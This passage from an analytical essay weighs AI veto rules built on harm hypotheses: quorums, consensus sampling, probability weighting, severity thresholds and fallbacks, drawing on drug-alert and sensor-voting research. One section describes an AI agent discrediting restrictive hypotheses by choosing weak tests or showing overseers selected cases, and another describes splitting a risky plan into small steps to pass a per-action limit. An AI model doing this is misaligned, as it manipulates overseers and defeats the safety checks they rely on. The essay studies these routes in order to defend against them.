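Anthropic made a different concession to competition in February 2026. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready. The third version dropped this commitment to pause unilaterally. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It also said that tests had not made it clear when a model became dangerous, that governments were reluctant to regulate, and that a company would struggle to meet the strictest requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not have helped anyone.

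Anthropic gave up the automatic veto mainly because of the displacement argument, applied to a whole company. According to this argument, refusing to train powerful models would no longer prevent the harm, since others would train them anyway. Anthropic remained concerned that training them is dangerous.

The distinction matters because displacement is no evidence against a harm hypothesis. A poison is just as deadly if a thousand other chemists would sell it. A developer that lifts a veto for this reason should record the hypothesis as credible and explain why it is acting anyway. Then it can restore the veto if rivals agree to the same limits. If it instead convinces itself that the danger was never serious, it will have no reason to seek such an agreement.

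Some versions of the veto would weaken automatically when users could get refused answers elsewhere. LawZero's guardrail compares the risk of answering with the risk of staying silent. If an answer carries a 10 per cent chance of harm and silence carries a chance of one in 10,000, answering multiplies the odds of harm by about 1,100. But if there is a 60 per cent chance that a refused user gets the same answer elsewhere, silence carries a risk of about 6 per cent, and answering multiplies the odds by only 1.7. The harm hypothesis and its probability are unchanged, but a guardrail that tolerated a doubling of the odds would now release the answer.

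This is reasonable if the estimate of displacement is right. But every developer can make the same estimate about the others. If two companies each expect the other to answer, both may answer, even though neither would if it expected the other to refuse. A guardrail that counts displacement therefore needs evidence that a rival would provide equivalent help, not just that a rival exists.

### Pruning by evidence and pruning by cost

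The third step of the argument is dropping harm hypotheses because they make the system less competitive. To users, this looks the same as dropping them because of evidence, since both permit more actions, but only evidence makes those actions less likely to be harmful.

In the example with ten actions, dropping H3, the most restrictive hypothesis, unblocks three actions that are harmless if H2 is true and harmful if H3 is true. The designers cannot tell which is true from the number of blocked actions. They could tell from a trustworthy finding that action 4 is harmless, because that would refute H3.

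Designers might still want to weigh cost when no such finding is available. Suppose H3 has one chance in twenty of being true, and the agent would take all three actions if it could. Let *g* be the value gained from each action if H3 is false, and *h* the loss from each if H3 is true. On average, dropping H3 gains 3 × 0.95 × *g* and loses 3 × 0.05 × *h*. It is worthwhile only if

*h* < 19 × *g*

The number of blocked actions cancels out. If H3 blocked 300 actions instead of three, both the gain from dropping it if it were false and the loss if it were true would be a hundred times as large. So blocking the most actions is not in itself a reason to prune a hypothesis. The designers need to know how probable the hypothesis is and how bad the harm would be compared with the value of the work.

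The calculation also brings back the averaging that the veto was meant to avoid, and it depends on a probability that may be little more than a guess. If H3's probability were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 20, the limit would be 99 times *g*. People who want the blocked actions will readily believe the lower probability.

We should expect that a hypothesis that makes the agent less competitive will sometimes be the important one. One reason is that a veto protects people only when it stops something the agent would otherwise have done. An absorbed hypothesis such as H1 doesn't make the agent less competitive, but it also protects nobody. A hypothesis that forbids only things nobody wants can stay in the set for years without a complaint. If designers repeatedly remove whichever hypothesis causes the most complaints, they will end up with a set that hardly ever affects the agent's behaviour.

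The second reason is that great benefits and great harms often come from the same ability. Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security company NCC Group, explains that asking an AI system to exploit a bug can be an essential step in confirming that the bug is real and needs fixing. The same request can also guide an attacker. A model that is better at this work is more useful to defenders and more dangerous when attackers use it, so the veto gives up more benefit as the harm it may prevent grows. In the exploding bandit, too, the arms with the highest rewards were the most likely to explode.

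Dropping a hypothesis because its veto is inconvenient can also look like a neutral technical adjustment. Raising α, the parameter that sets how credible a hypothesis must be, removes the least credible hypotheses regardless of what they block. But if designers try several values and choose the first that removes that veto, they are still dropping the hypothesis because of what it blocks.

### An agent that wants a hypothesis gone

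The agent itself may have an incentive to get hypotheses dropped. If its training rewards completed tasks, every new permission gives it more ways to earn reward. An agent capable enough to understand this could try to discredit the hypotheses that restrict it most, for example by sending its overseers only the cases in which a veto looks silly.

If every label were correct, no selection of cases could refute a true hypothesis. When evidence only makes a hypothesis more or less probable, though, the choice of test matters, even if everyone reports the results honestly. Suppose H3 has a 10 per cent chance of being true and leaves the plausible set if this falls below 5 per cent. The agent can propose one of two tests, neither of which ever raises a false alarm:

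| Test | Chance of detecting the danger if H3 is true | Chance that H3 leaves the set | Chance that H3 leaves the set if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Weak | 53% | 95% | 47% |

When the weak test finds nothing, the probability of H3 falls from 10 per cent to just under 5 per cent, which is barely enough to remove it. The agent prefers this test because it is five percentage points more likely to end in permission. That increase comes entirely from cases in which H3 is true and the test misses the danger.

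Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this kind of influence in the economics paper *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their main example, a prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run and must report the result truthfully. The judge knows this and reasons correctly, yet the prosecutor can still get more defendants convicted than are guilty. An overseer who updates perfectly on an agent's evidence is in the judge's position.

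A developer can do the same without the agent's help. If the team that wants to release a product also designs the tests, it has a reason to stop looking for risks once the risk estimate is just low enough to allow release.

### Alerts that doctors override

Hospitals have long dealt with warnings that are usually unnecessary. Prescribing software alerts doctors to possible dangers such as allergies, drug interactions and excessive doses, and doctors can normally override the alerts. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of drug safety alerts.

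Many overrides are correct, and this is where the danger lies. A doctor who has rightly dismissed twenty alerts in a morning may dismiss the next one without reading it. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, studied about 157,000 alerts and judged whether a sample of the overrides had been appropriate. Clinicians overrode roughly half of all alerts, and roughly half of those overrides were appropriate. Two types of alert gave very different results:

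| Type of alert | Share that clinicians overrode | Share of those overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |

Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts almost equally often. Only about 6 in every 100 allergy alerts led to an inappropriate override, compared with about 69 in 100 kidney alerts. A hospital that switched off its most frequently overridden alerts would have treated the two types alike, and would have lost the kidney alerts, which doctors needed to take more seriously.

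An AI agent under a strict veto cannot override a hypothesis, but the people around it can still become careless in this way. They may approve every exception, reword requests until one gets through (as ExtraHop's team did for a legitimate purpose), or ask the developer to remove the filter. Judging by the hospital figures, frequent false alarms from one hypothesis may weaken people's trust in others. If so, dropping a hypothesis that evidence has refuted would also give users more reason to respect the remaining vetoes. But how often people override a veto is poor evidence of whether it is right.

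### Protecting the set

The simplest way to make it harder to remove hypotheses because of their conservatism cost is to record a reason for every removal, stating whether evidence or that cost was decisive and what would justify restoring the hypothesis. Designers can also keep a removed hypothesis running without a veto and log the actions it would have blocked. If one of those actions causes harm, they will know which hypothesis predicted it. With H3, they would learn this after the first harmful action, perhaps in time to prevent the other two. The log is of little use if the first harm is a catastrophe, so hypotheses about catastrophes need stronger protection against removal.

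A fixed standard of evidence, chosen before anyone knows which hypotheses will make the agent less competitive, helps guard against both wishful estimates and weak tests. It must set a minimum quality for the test as well as a threshold for the final probability. In the example, the rule dropped H3 once its probability fell below 5 per cent, which allowed the agent to use a test that missed the danger almost half the time. If the rule also required tests to detect a real danger at least 95 per cent of the time, a clear result would reduce the probability of H3 from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent, and a true H3 would have at most a 5 per cent chance of being dropped after a single test. The rule must also limit repeated tests, because someone who could keep running independent tests until one found nothing, and ignore the rest, would eventually remove a true hypothesis even with a good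 test.

The third protection is to give control of the plausible set to people who do not gain from new permissions. The agent and the product team could propose removals and submit evidence, but these custodians would choose the tests and decide whether to accept each removal. They would need access to the full record, including cases the agent had not selected.

Custodians have biases too. If they are blamed for every harm but never hear about the work that went undone, they will keep hypotheses that evidence has all but refuted. A company that counts its successful blocks but not its over-refusals is in roughly the same position. Custodians therefore need reliable figures on the conservatism cost, so that they can test the hypotheses that block the most useful work early and thoroughly, at the same standard of evidence as any other. If a test is inconclusive, the designers must either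 keep the full veto and accept the lost work, or decide how much of the veto to give up.

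## Rules that keep part of the veto

Designers who find the full veto too conservative can keep every plausible hypothesis but give each objection less weight. Alternatively, they can keep the veto intact and give the agent a better fallback than doing nothing.

### Requiring two objections

The simplest partial veto blocks an action only if at least two hypotheses predict that it will cause harm. In the ten-action example, this rule ends over-refusal but permits action 3, which is harmful, because only the true hypothesis predicts the harm. The rule is safe only if, for every harmful action, at least one other hypothesis also predicts harm.

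The count also depends on how finely the designers divide their hypotheses, even when the division adds no information about harm. Suppose they replace H2 with two versions that agree about these ten actions and differ only about some other case. Action 3 is now harmful under two hypotheses, so the agent refuses it. Splitting H3 in the same way would make the agent again refuse actions 4, 5 and 6.

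In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tested a similar rule on language models. They trained four copies of one model on four datasets and combined the copies' predictions for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Under their unanimous rule, a token's score is the lowest probability that any copy gives it, so a single copy can suppress it. Under a quorum of three, the score is the third-highest probability, so two copies are needed to suppress a token.

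Three of the four datasets taught the model to end its replies with a joke. Each of the four also taught it to begin with a particular prefix, which stood for an unwanted behaviour. The unanimous rule removed the prefixes, but it also removed the joke from all 128 test replies, because the copy trained on the fourth dataset had never learned it. The quorum rule kept the joke in 104 replies and still produced no prefixes.

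The quorum did badly when more of the copies shared an unwanted behaviour. In another test, it gave bad medical advice in 1 of 80 replies when one of the four copies had learned to do so, in 13 when two had, and in 36 when three had. With three bad copies, the only good one was in the same position as H2 with action 3. Narang and colleagues advise setting the quorum higher than the number of sources likely to share any one fault, but no higher than the number that teach the useful behaviour. That works only if the useful behaviour has more support than any fault, and true objections to an action are not guaranteed to outnumber false ones.

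### Why voting works for sensors

Engineers have long used voting rules in systems that shut down dangerous machinery. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* distinguishes two ways such a system can fail. It may not act when there is a hazard, or it may act when there is none. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) describes two switches in series, either of which can break the circuit and stop the process. Each switch therefore has a veto, which makes missed hazards rarer but false shutdowns more common.

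Suppose that three independent sensors each miss a hazard 1 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time:

| Rule for shutting down | Missed hazards | False shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor on its own | 1% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 0.0001% | 14.3% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three | 3% | 0.01% |

If one alarm is enough, the system misses a hazard only when all three sensors do, with probability 0.01³. If two alarms are required, it misses a hazard whenever at least two sensors do. There are three pairs of sensors, so Instrumentation Tools' *2oo3 Voting Architecture* gives this arrangement three times the failure rate of a two-sensor system in which either alarm is enough. The arrangement also has three times as many false shutdowns as a two-sensor system that needs both alarms. Requiring two alarms out of three still results in fewer missed hazards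 and fewer false shutdowns than using a single sensor.

According to Ye's *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (2020), the international standard IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a rate of false shutdowns for each safety function. Ye adds that safety engineers often concentrate on missed hazards and are unfamiliar with this rate. Designers of AI agents could likewise specify a rate of over-refusal, whichever rule they use.

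The success of two-out-of-three voting with sensors does not carry over to harm hypotheses, because the hypotheses differ on what the hazard is. Sensors all measure the same hazard with some noise, so if one gas detector sounds and two identical ones do not, their silence is evidence that the first is faulty. Suppose instead that two harm hypotheses define death as the heart stopping, and a third defines it as the permanent loss of brain function. If an action would destroy a patient's brain while a machine kept the heart beating, only the third would count it as fatal. The other two would permit the action because of how they define death, so their results are not evidence that it is safe.

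Errors among hypotheses also follow a different pattern from sensor errors. In the sensor example, when a hazard is real, exactly one of the three sensors detects it about three times in 10,000. But for a certain kind of action, a true hypothesis may always be the only one that predicts harm, and checking the others again will not change their predictions.

Language models that answer the same question are an intermediate case because some of their mistakes are independent and others are shared. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families answered hard competition problems from OlympiadBench. All four agreed on 53 per cent of the problems, and 92.5 per cent of those answers were right. Requiring only three to agree gave answers to 72 per cent of the problems, of which 88.8 per cent were right. About 78 per cent of the additional answers were therefore correct. That accuracy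 may be acceptable for mathematics homework but not for actions that could kill someone.

On two other tests, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, even unanimous answers were right only 77 and 70 per cent of the time, because the models shared many of their errors. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) points out that a two-out-of-three vote misses every case where all three models agree on a wrong answer. A full veto would miss these cases too, and it has the same weakness when the true hypothesis is missing from the plausible set.

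### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, designed a partial veto that applies to the answers of language models. It takes *k* models and a number *s*, which is how many of them the designer assumes to be safe. Nobody has to know which ones. The method relies on the fact that a program can calculate how likely a model was to give any particular answer, even one that another model wrote. For each prompt, it works as follows:

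1. Choose one of the *k* models at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the *k* models gives to this answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest figures divided by the average of all *k*.
4. If the answer fails this test, start again. After *R* failures, abstain.

For example, suppose two models give an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and *s* is 1. The lower probability is 0.1 and the average is 0.3, so the program accepts the answer one time in three. The answer comes up in 30 per cent of rounds and is accepted in a third of those, or 10 per cent of all rounds. The second model alone would give it equally often, so the first model cannot make the answer more common than that in a single round.

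The value of *s* determines how much of the veto remains. Suppose that three models give an answer probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0. With *s* = 1, the acceptance probability is zero, so the third model has a full veto. With *s* = 2, the two lowest probabilities average 0.3 and all three average 0.4, so the program accepts the answer 75 per cent of the time. With *s* = 3, it accepts every answer.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of giving an unsafe answer is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. In each round, the chance of returning a particular answer is the average of the *s* lowest probabilities that the models assign to it. That average cannot exceed the average for any *s* models, including the safest ones, and there are at most *R* rounds. If *R* is 10, *s* is 1, and one of two models has a one in a million chance of planting a security flaw in a program,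 the combined system has at most a one in 100,000 chance of planting one, even if the other model always does.

The guarantee holds for every possible set of unsafe answers at once, so designers do not have to define harm or detect it. This matters for hidden messages and planted flaws, some of which no one can find by inspecting the answer. But they do have to choose *s* correctly. If they set it at 2 and only one model is safe, the average includes an unsafe model and the limit may be useless. Only *s* = 1 protects against every fault that a single safe model would avoid.

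In a talk with the same title, Kalai (2025) said that the method suits harms that a well-behaved model would almost never cause. If today's models have about a 5 per cent chance of complying with a jailbreak, a limit of ten times that figure is 50 per cent, which gives little protection. The guarantee also applies to each prompt separately, so the risk can accumulate over many prompts.

The cost is abstention. Let *Z* be the chance that a round produces an accepted answer. The program then abstains with probability

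(1 − *Z*)ᴿ

With *Z* = 0.1 and *R* = 10 rounds, the program abstains on 35 per cent of prompts. Raising *R* to 50 cuts this to 0.5 per cent but makes the limit on risk five times as high. With *Z* = 0.001 and *R* = 10, the program abstains on 99 per cent of prompts.

Such low values are realistic because even two harmless models seldom give the same long answer. They may choose different words, and the method cannot distinguish this from a disagreement about safety. A program that never abstained would have to accept more risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that, whatever its method, it could make some answer at least 1/*Z* times as likely as the safe models do on average, which is a thousandfold increase when *Z* = 0.001.

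Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the method in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* and found that it abstained on about three-quarters of requests. Their remedy keeps a record of the rejected answers. If every round fails, it takes those that came closest to acceptance and returns the one that the most confident models favour most strongly, so it always answers. They ran both methods with groups of safe models and simulated unsafe ones:

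| Average result | Consensus sampling | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 75.75% | 0% |
| Answer from a safe model | 12.56% | 77.42% |
| Answer from an unsafe model | 11.69% | 22.58% |

The last row is 100 per cent minus the other two. Cui and colleagues describe the result as a fivefold increase in the safe rate, which counts abstentions as failures. Among the answers users received, the share from safe models rose from 52 to 77 per cent, but the share of all requests answered by an unsafe model nearly doubled. Whether the remedy is an improvement depends on how much worse an unsafe answer is than no answer, and the veto exists for cases where it is much worse.

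Their proof that the remedy is safe also requires that the chance of every round failing become negligible. In their experiments, the original method abstained about 76 per cent of the time, meaning that every round failed.

In one test by Narang and colleagues, consensus sampling abstained even more often, on all 64 requests. The two models had each learned to begin nearly every answer with its own prefix, so they had almost no complete answers in common. When the researchers applied their unanimous rule to each token and trained a new model on the results, that model kept the joke in 94 per cent of its answers and never used either prefix.

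Vetoing smaller pieces can save the harmless parts of an answer, but it is less suitable when the harm comes from the pieces combined. Testers at Trajectory Labs, for instance, split a cyberattack into requests that each looked defensive or educational.

### Weighing objections by probability

Catholic theologians disagreed about cautious rules in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Jansenists held that people ought to avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong. Jesuits were more permissive. They held, for instance, that people may act on a principle at least as probable as the one forbidding the action. The Jansenist position is close to the full veto, while the Jesuit one gives more weight to more probable objections.

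An agent could follow a weighted rule by adding up the probabilities of the hypotheses that condemn an action and refusing if the total exceeds a limit. Suppose the limit is 25 per cent in the example with ten actions:

| Stage | H1 | H2 (true) | H3 | H4 | Harmful actions permitted | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30% | 10% | 40% | 20% | 3 | 4, 5, 6 |
| After more evidence | 10% | 70% | 10% | 10% | none | none |

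At the early stage, the rule is wrong about four of the ten actions and less safe than the full veto. Later it is right about all ten, while the full veto would still refuse four harmless actions. A weighted veto therefore improves as evidence accumulates, even if the evidence never completely refutes a hypothesis. It does not help with pairs of hypotheses such as "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded", because ordinary evidence does not change their relative probability.

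Splitting a hypothesis in two raises a count of objections but leaves their total probability unchanged, because the two versions share the original's probability. But a total that ignores severity treats slight and massive harms alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an action that would benefit one human very slightly and do massive harm to some animals. Someone who gives a 49 per cent probability to the view that these animals matter morally would be reckless to go ahead just because the opposite view is slightly more probable.

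Many philosophers recommend multiplying the probability that an action is wrong by how wrong it would be. This requires a common scale for harms under different hypotheses. Suppose one moral theory forbids killing one person to save five, while under another, letting the five die would be worse. It is unclear how to compare the wrongness of the killing under the first theory with the four additional deaths under the second. The full veto avoids this problem because it depends only on whether each hypothesis rules out the action.

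Another approach keeps a full veto against large risks of a serious wrong but weighs small risks against the benefits. Suppose killing an innocent person counts as −1,000, while the value of saving lives rises with each life saved but never exceeds 100. Then no number of lives saved can justify an action that is certain to kill an innocent person. A 5 per cent risk of killing one counts as −50, so saving enough lives can outweigh it, but no number of lives saved can outweigh a risk above 10 per cent.

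The drawback is that additional lives saved count for less and less. Once the total is near its upper limit, the agent will prefer a chance of saving some large number of people to a very slightly smaller chance of saving a greater number, however large.

### Reserving the veto for severe harm

Designers can instead give a hypothesis a veto only when it predicts severe harm. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes a version of the precautionary principle that works this way. That version calls for phasing out or significantly restricting an activity if it could lead to a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism.

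In the example with ten actions, suppose H2 predicts that actions 1, 2 and 3 will kill someone, while H3 and H4 predict nothing worse than scratched paint. If only predicted deaths can veto an action, the agent avoids the three harmful actions and may take any of the others. If H2 instead predicts scratched paint and H3 predicts deaths, the agent takes action 3 and scratches something, but it still refuses actions 4, 5 and 6. Unlike requiring two objections, this rule limits how bad any one mistake can be, but it doesn't limit how many minor harms the agent does.

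Someone still has to decide what counts as severe. If each hypothesis supplies its own ratings, one that rates any fish's death as catastrophic can still block every fishing trip. If the designers apply a single scale to all hypotheses, that scale is a partial account of harm and may be wrong. An agent that rated only physical injuries as severe would ignore a hypothesis that predicted financial ruin.

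Irreversibility is often easier to judge than harm. An agent can usually tell whether a file has a backup without knowing whether deleting the file would harm anyone. But undoing an action does not always undo its effects. A bank can unfreeze an account that its agent froze by mistake, but by then the owner may have missed a rent payment.

A veto limited to severe or irreversible harm also lets the agent learn from its own actions, which the full veto does not. When the agent takes an action that would cause minor harm under one hypothesis, the result can be evidence for or against that hypothesis, provided that somebody can recognise the harm. For example, if the agent scratched something with action 3, its designers would have evidence for H2.

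Under this rule, the agent must still deal with doubtful predictions of catastrophe. A plausible mechanism for harm may be extremely improbable, and unless designers set a minimum probability, one such mechanism can block an action forever.

### Ignoring improbable hypotheses

One rule counts a hypothesis as plausible only if it meets a minimum probability, such as the one Bengio and colleagues control with α, and lets any plausible hypothesis veto an action. It seems necessary to tolerate some small risks, since almost any action might kill someone, but philosophers have raised serious objections to ignoring risks merely because they are small.

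Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that applying a cut-off either means ignoring risks that nobody should ignore, such as the certain death of one person, or is impossible for ordinary people with limited information. Suppose an agent has 200 hypotheses, each with a probability of 0.5 per cent, and each predicts that an action will kill a different person. A cut-off of 1 per cent removes all 200, although the agent should be certain that somebody will die. The α rule does not remove them all, because it compares each hypothesis with a running total and always keeps the most probable one.

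The agent could apply the cut-off to the total probability that an action will kill someone. It would then refuse this action, but it would have to find every small risk before deciding whether it could ignore them. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) describes this as a choice between applying the principle locally and globally. The article replies to Aven and Seif, who defend the principle as useful for handling risk in practice.

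Frank Jackson and Michael Smith found a similar problem with combining actions. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop a skier is to shoot. Shooting is permissible if the skier is doing this on purpose, but absolutely forbidden if the skier is innocent. Suppose each skier has an independent 6 per cent chance of being innocent, and the rule allows any action with less than a 10 per cent chance of killing an innocent person. The rule allows shooting each skier separately, but forbids shooting both with one bullet, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 11.6 per cent.

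If a rule limits the risk of each action separately, an AI agent may be able to get a plan approved that would be too risky as a single action by splitting it into steps. An agent that benefits from permission would have a reason to do this, so designers need to apply the limit to whole plans.

Another argument against ignoring small probabilities involves a choice between two options for a million people. The first is certain to benefit one of them, chosen at random. The second has a one in a million chance of giving all of them a slightly larger benefit. Each person is equally likely to benefit under either option but would gain more under the second, so everyone has a reason to prefer it. A rule that ignored one in a million chances would treat the second option as worthless.

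These arguments make it hard to defend any particular cut-off as correct in principle. But an agent with limited time cannot examine every hypothesis, so its designers will need a cut-off in practice. They could prevent some of the worst mistakes by combining hypotheses under which an action is harmful for similar reasons before applying the cut-off.

### A weaker fallback

A fallback keeps the veto just as strict but replaces the null action with something more useful. In an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor named Jill has a patient with a skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it but not cure it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it and the other will kill the patient, and Jill cannot tell which is which.

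Two harm hypotheses fit what Jill knows, "B kills" and "C kills". The veto therefore rules out both drugs, but she can still prescribe A, the partial cure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns a value of 100 to the full cure, 90 to the partial one and −100 to death. The veto therefore leaves Jill 10 short of the value she could achieve if she knew which of B and C was safe. Without drug A, she would be 100 short, if leaving the complaint untreated counts as zero.

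Anthropic's switch from Fable 5 to a weaker model works the same way, as does handing a decision to a mentor. The system in *From Debate to Decision* sends doubtful cases to a reviewer. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) describes a medical system called MediQ that asks follow-up questions when it has too little information. Questions and reviews have an advantage over a weaker answer because they can produce evidence that refutes a hypothesis and restores permissions.

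One rule that Narang and colleagues tested compares each copy's prediction with that of the original model, before the additional training. If all the copies raise a token's probability, or all lower it, the rule makes the smallest of their changes. Otherwise it falls back to the original model's probability.

They used it to combine four copies of the original model. All four had learned to recognise what users were asking for, and one, two or three had also learned to give bad medical advice. They then trained a new model on the results. It recognised 86 to 88 per cent of requests correctly, about as many as the copies and well above the original model's 66 per cent. It gave bad medical advice in 2.5 to 5 per cent of replies, even when three of the four copies had learned to do so. With three such copies, the quorum had given bad medical advice in 45 per cent of replies.

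The result depends on the original model having been fairly safe. If it had given bad advice from the start, the rule would have returned to that advice whenever the copies disagreed. A fallback therefore also has to pass the veto. Human review can fail too, because reviewers who receive too many harmless cases may start to approve everything, as some doctors do with drug alerts.

A fallback is also worth little if only the refused action will do. Drug A is nearly as good as a cure, but an older model may be of no use to a scientist who needs the new one's abilities. In such cases the designers have to return to the full veto or choose a rule that permits some of the disputed actions:

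| Rule | What it guarantees | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objections | no harm, if at least two hypotheses condemn every harmful action | refuses harmless actions that two hypotheses condemn | the true hypothesis stands alone |
| Consensus sampling | risk of at most *R* times the average of the *s* safest models | abstains often when models word their answers differently | fewer than *s* models are safe, or small risks accumulate |
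| Objections weighted by probability | the estimated chance that a permitted action is harmful stays below a limit | refuses harmless actions while false hypotheses remain probable | the true hypothesis still seems improbable |
| Veto for severe harm only | no severe harm, if the true hypothesis is in the set and the severity ratings are right | refuses harmless actions that any hypothesis links to severe harm | minor harms add up, or the ratings are wrong |
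| Minimum probability | the same as the full veto, while the true hypothesis stays above the minimum | refuses harmless actions that any remaining hypothesis condemns | the truth falls below the minimum, or many small risks combine |
| Full veto with a fallback | the same as the full veto, if the fallback is safe | gives a weaker result or takes up reviewers' time | the fallback is harmful, or no substitute will do |
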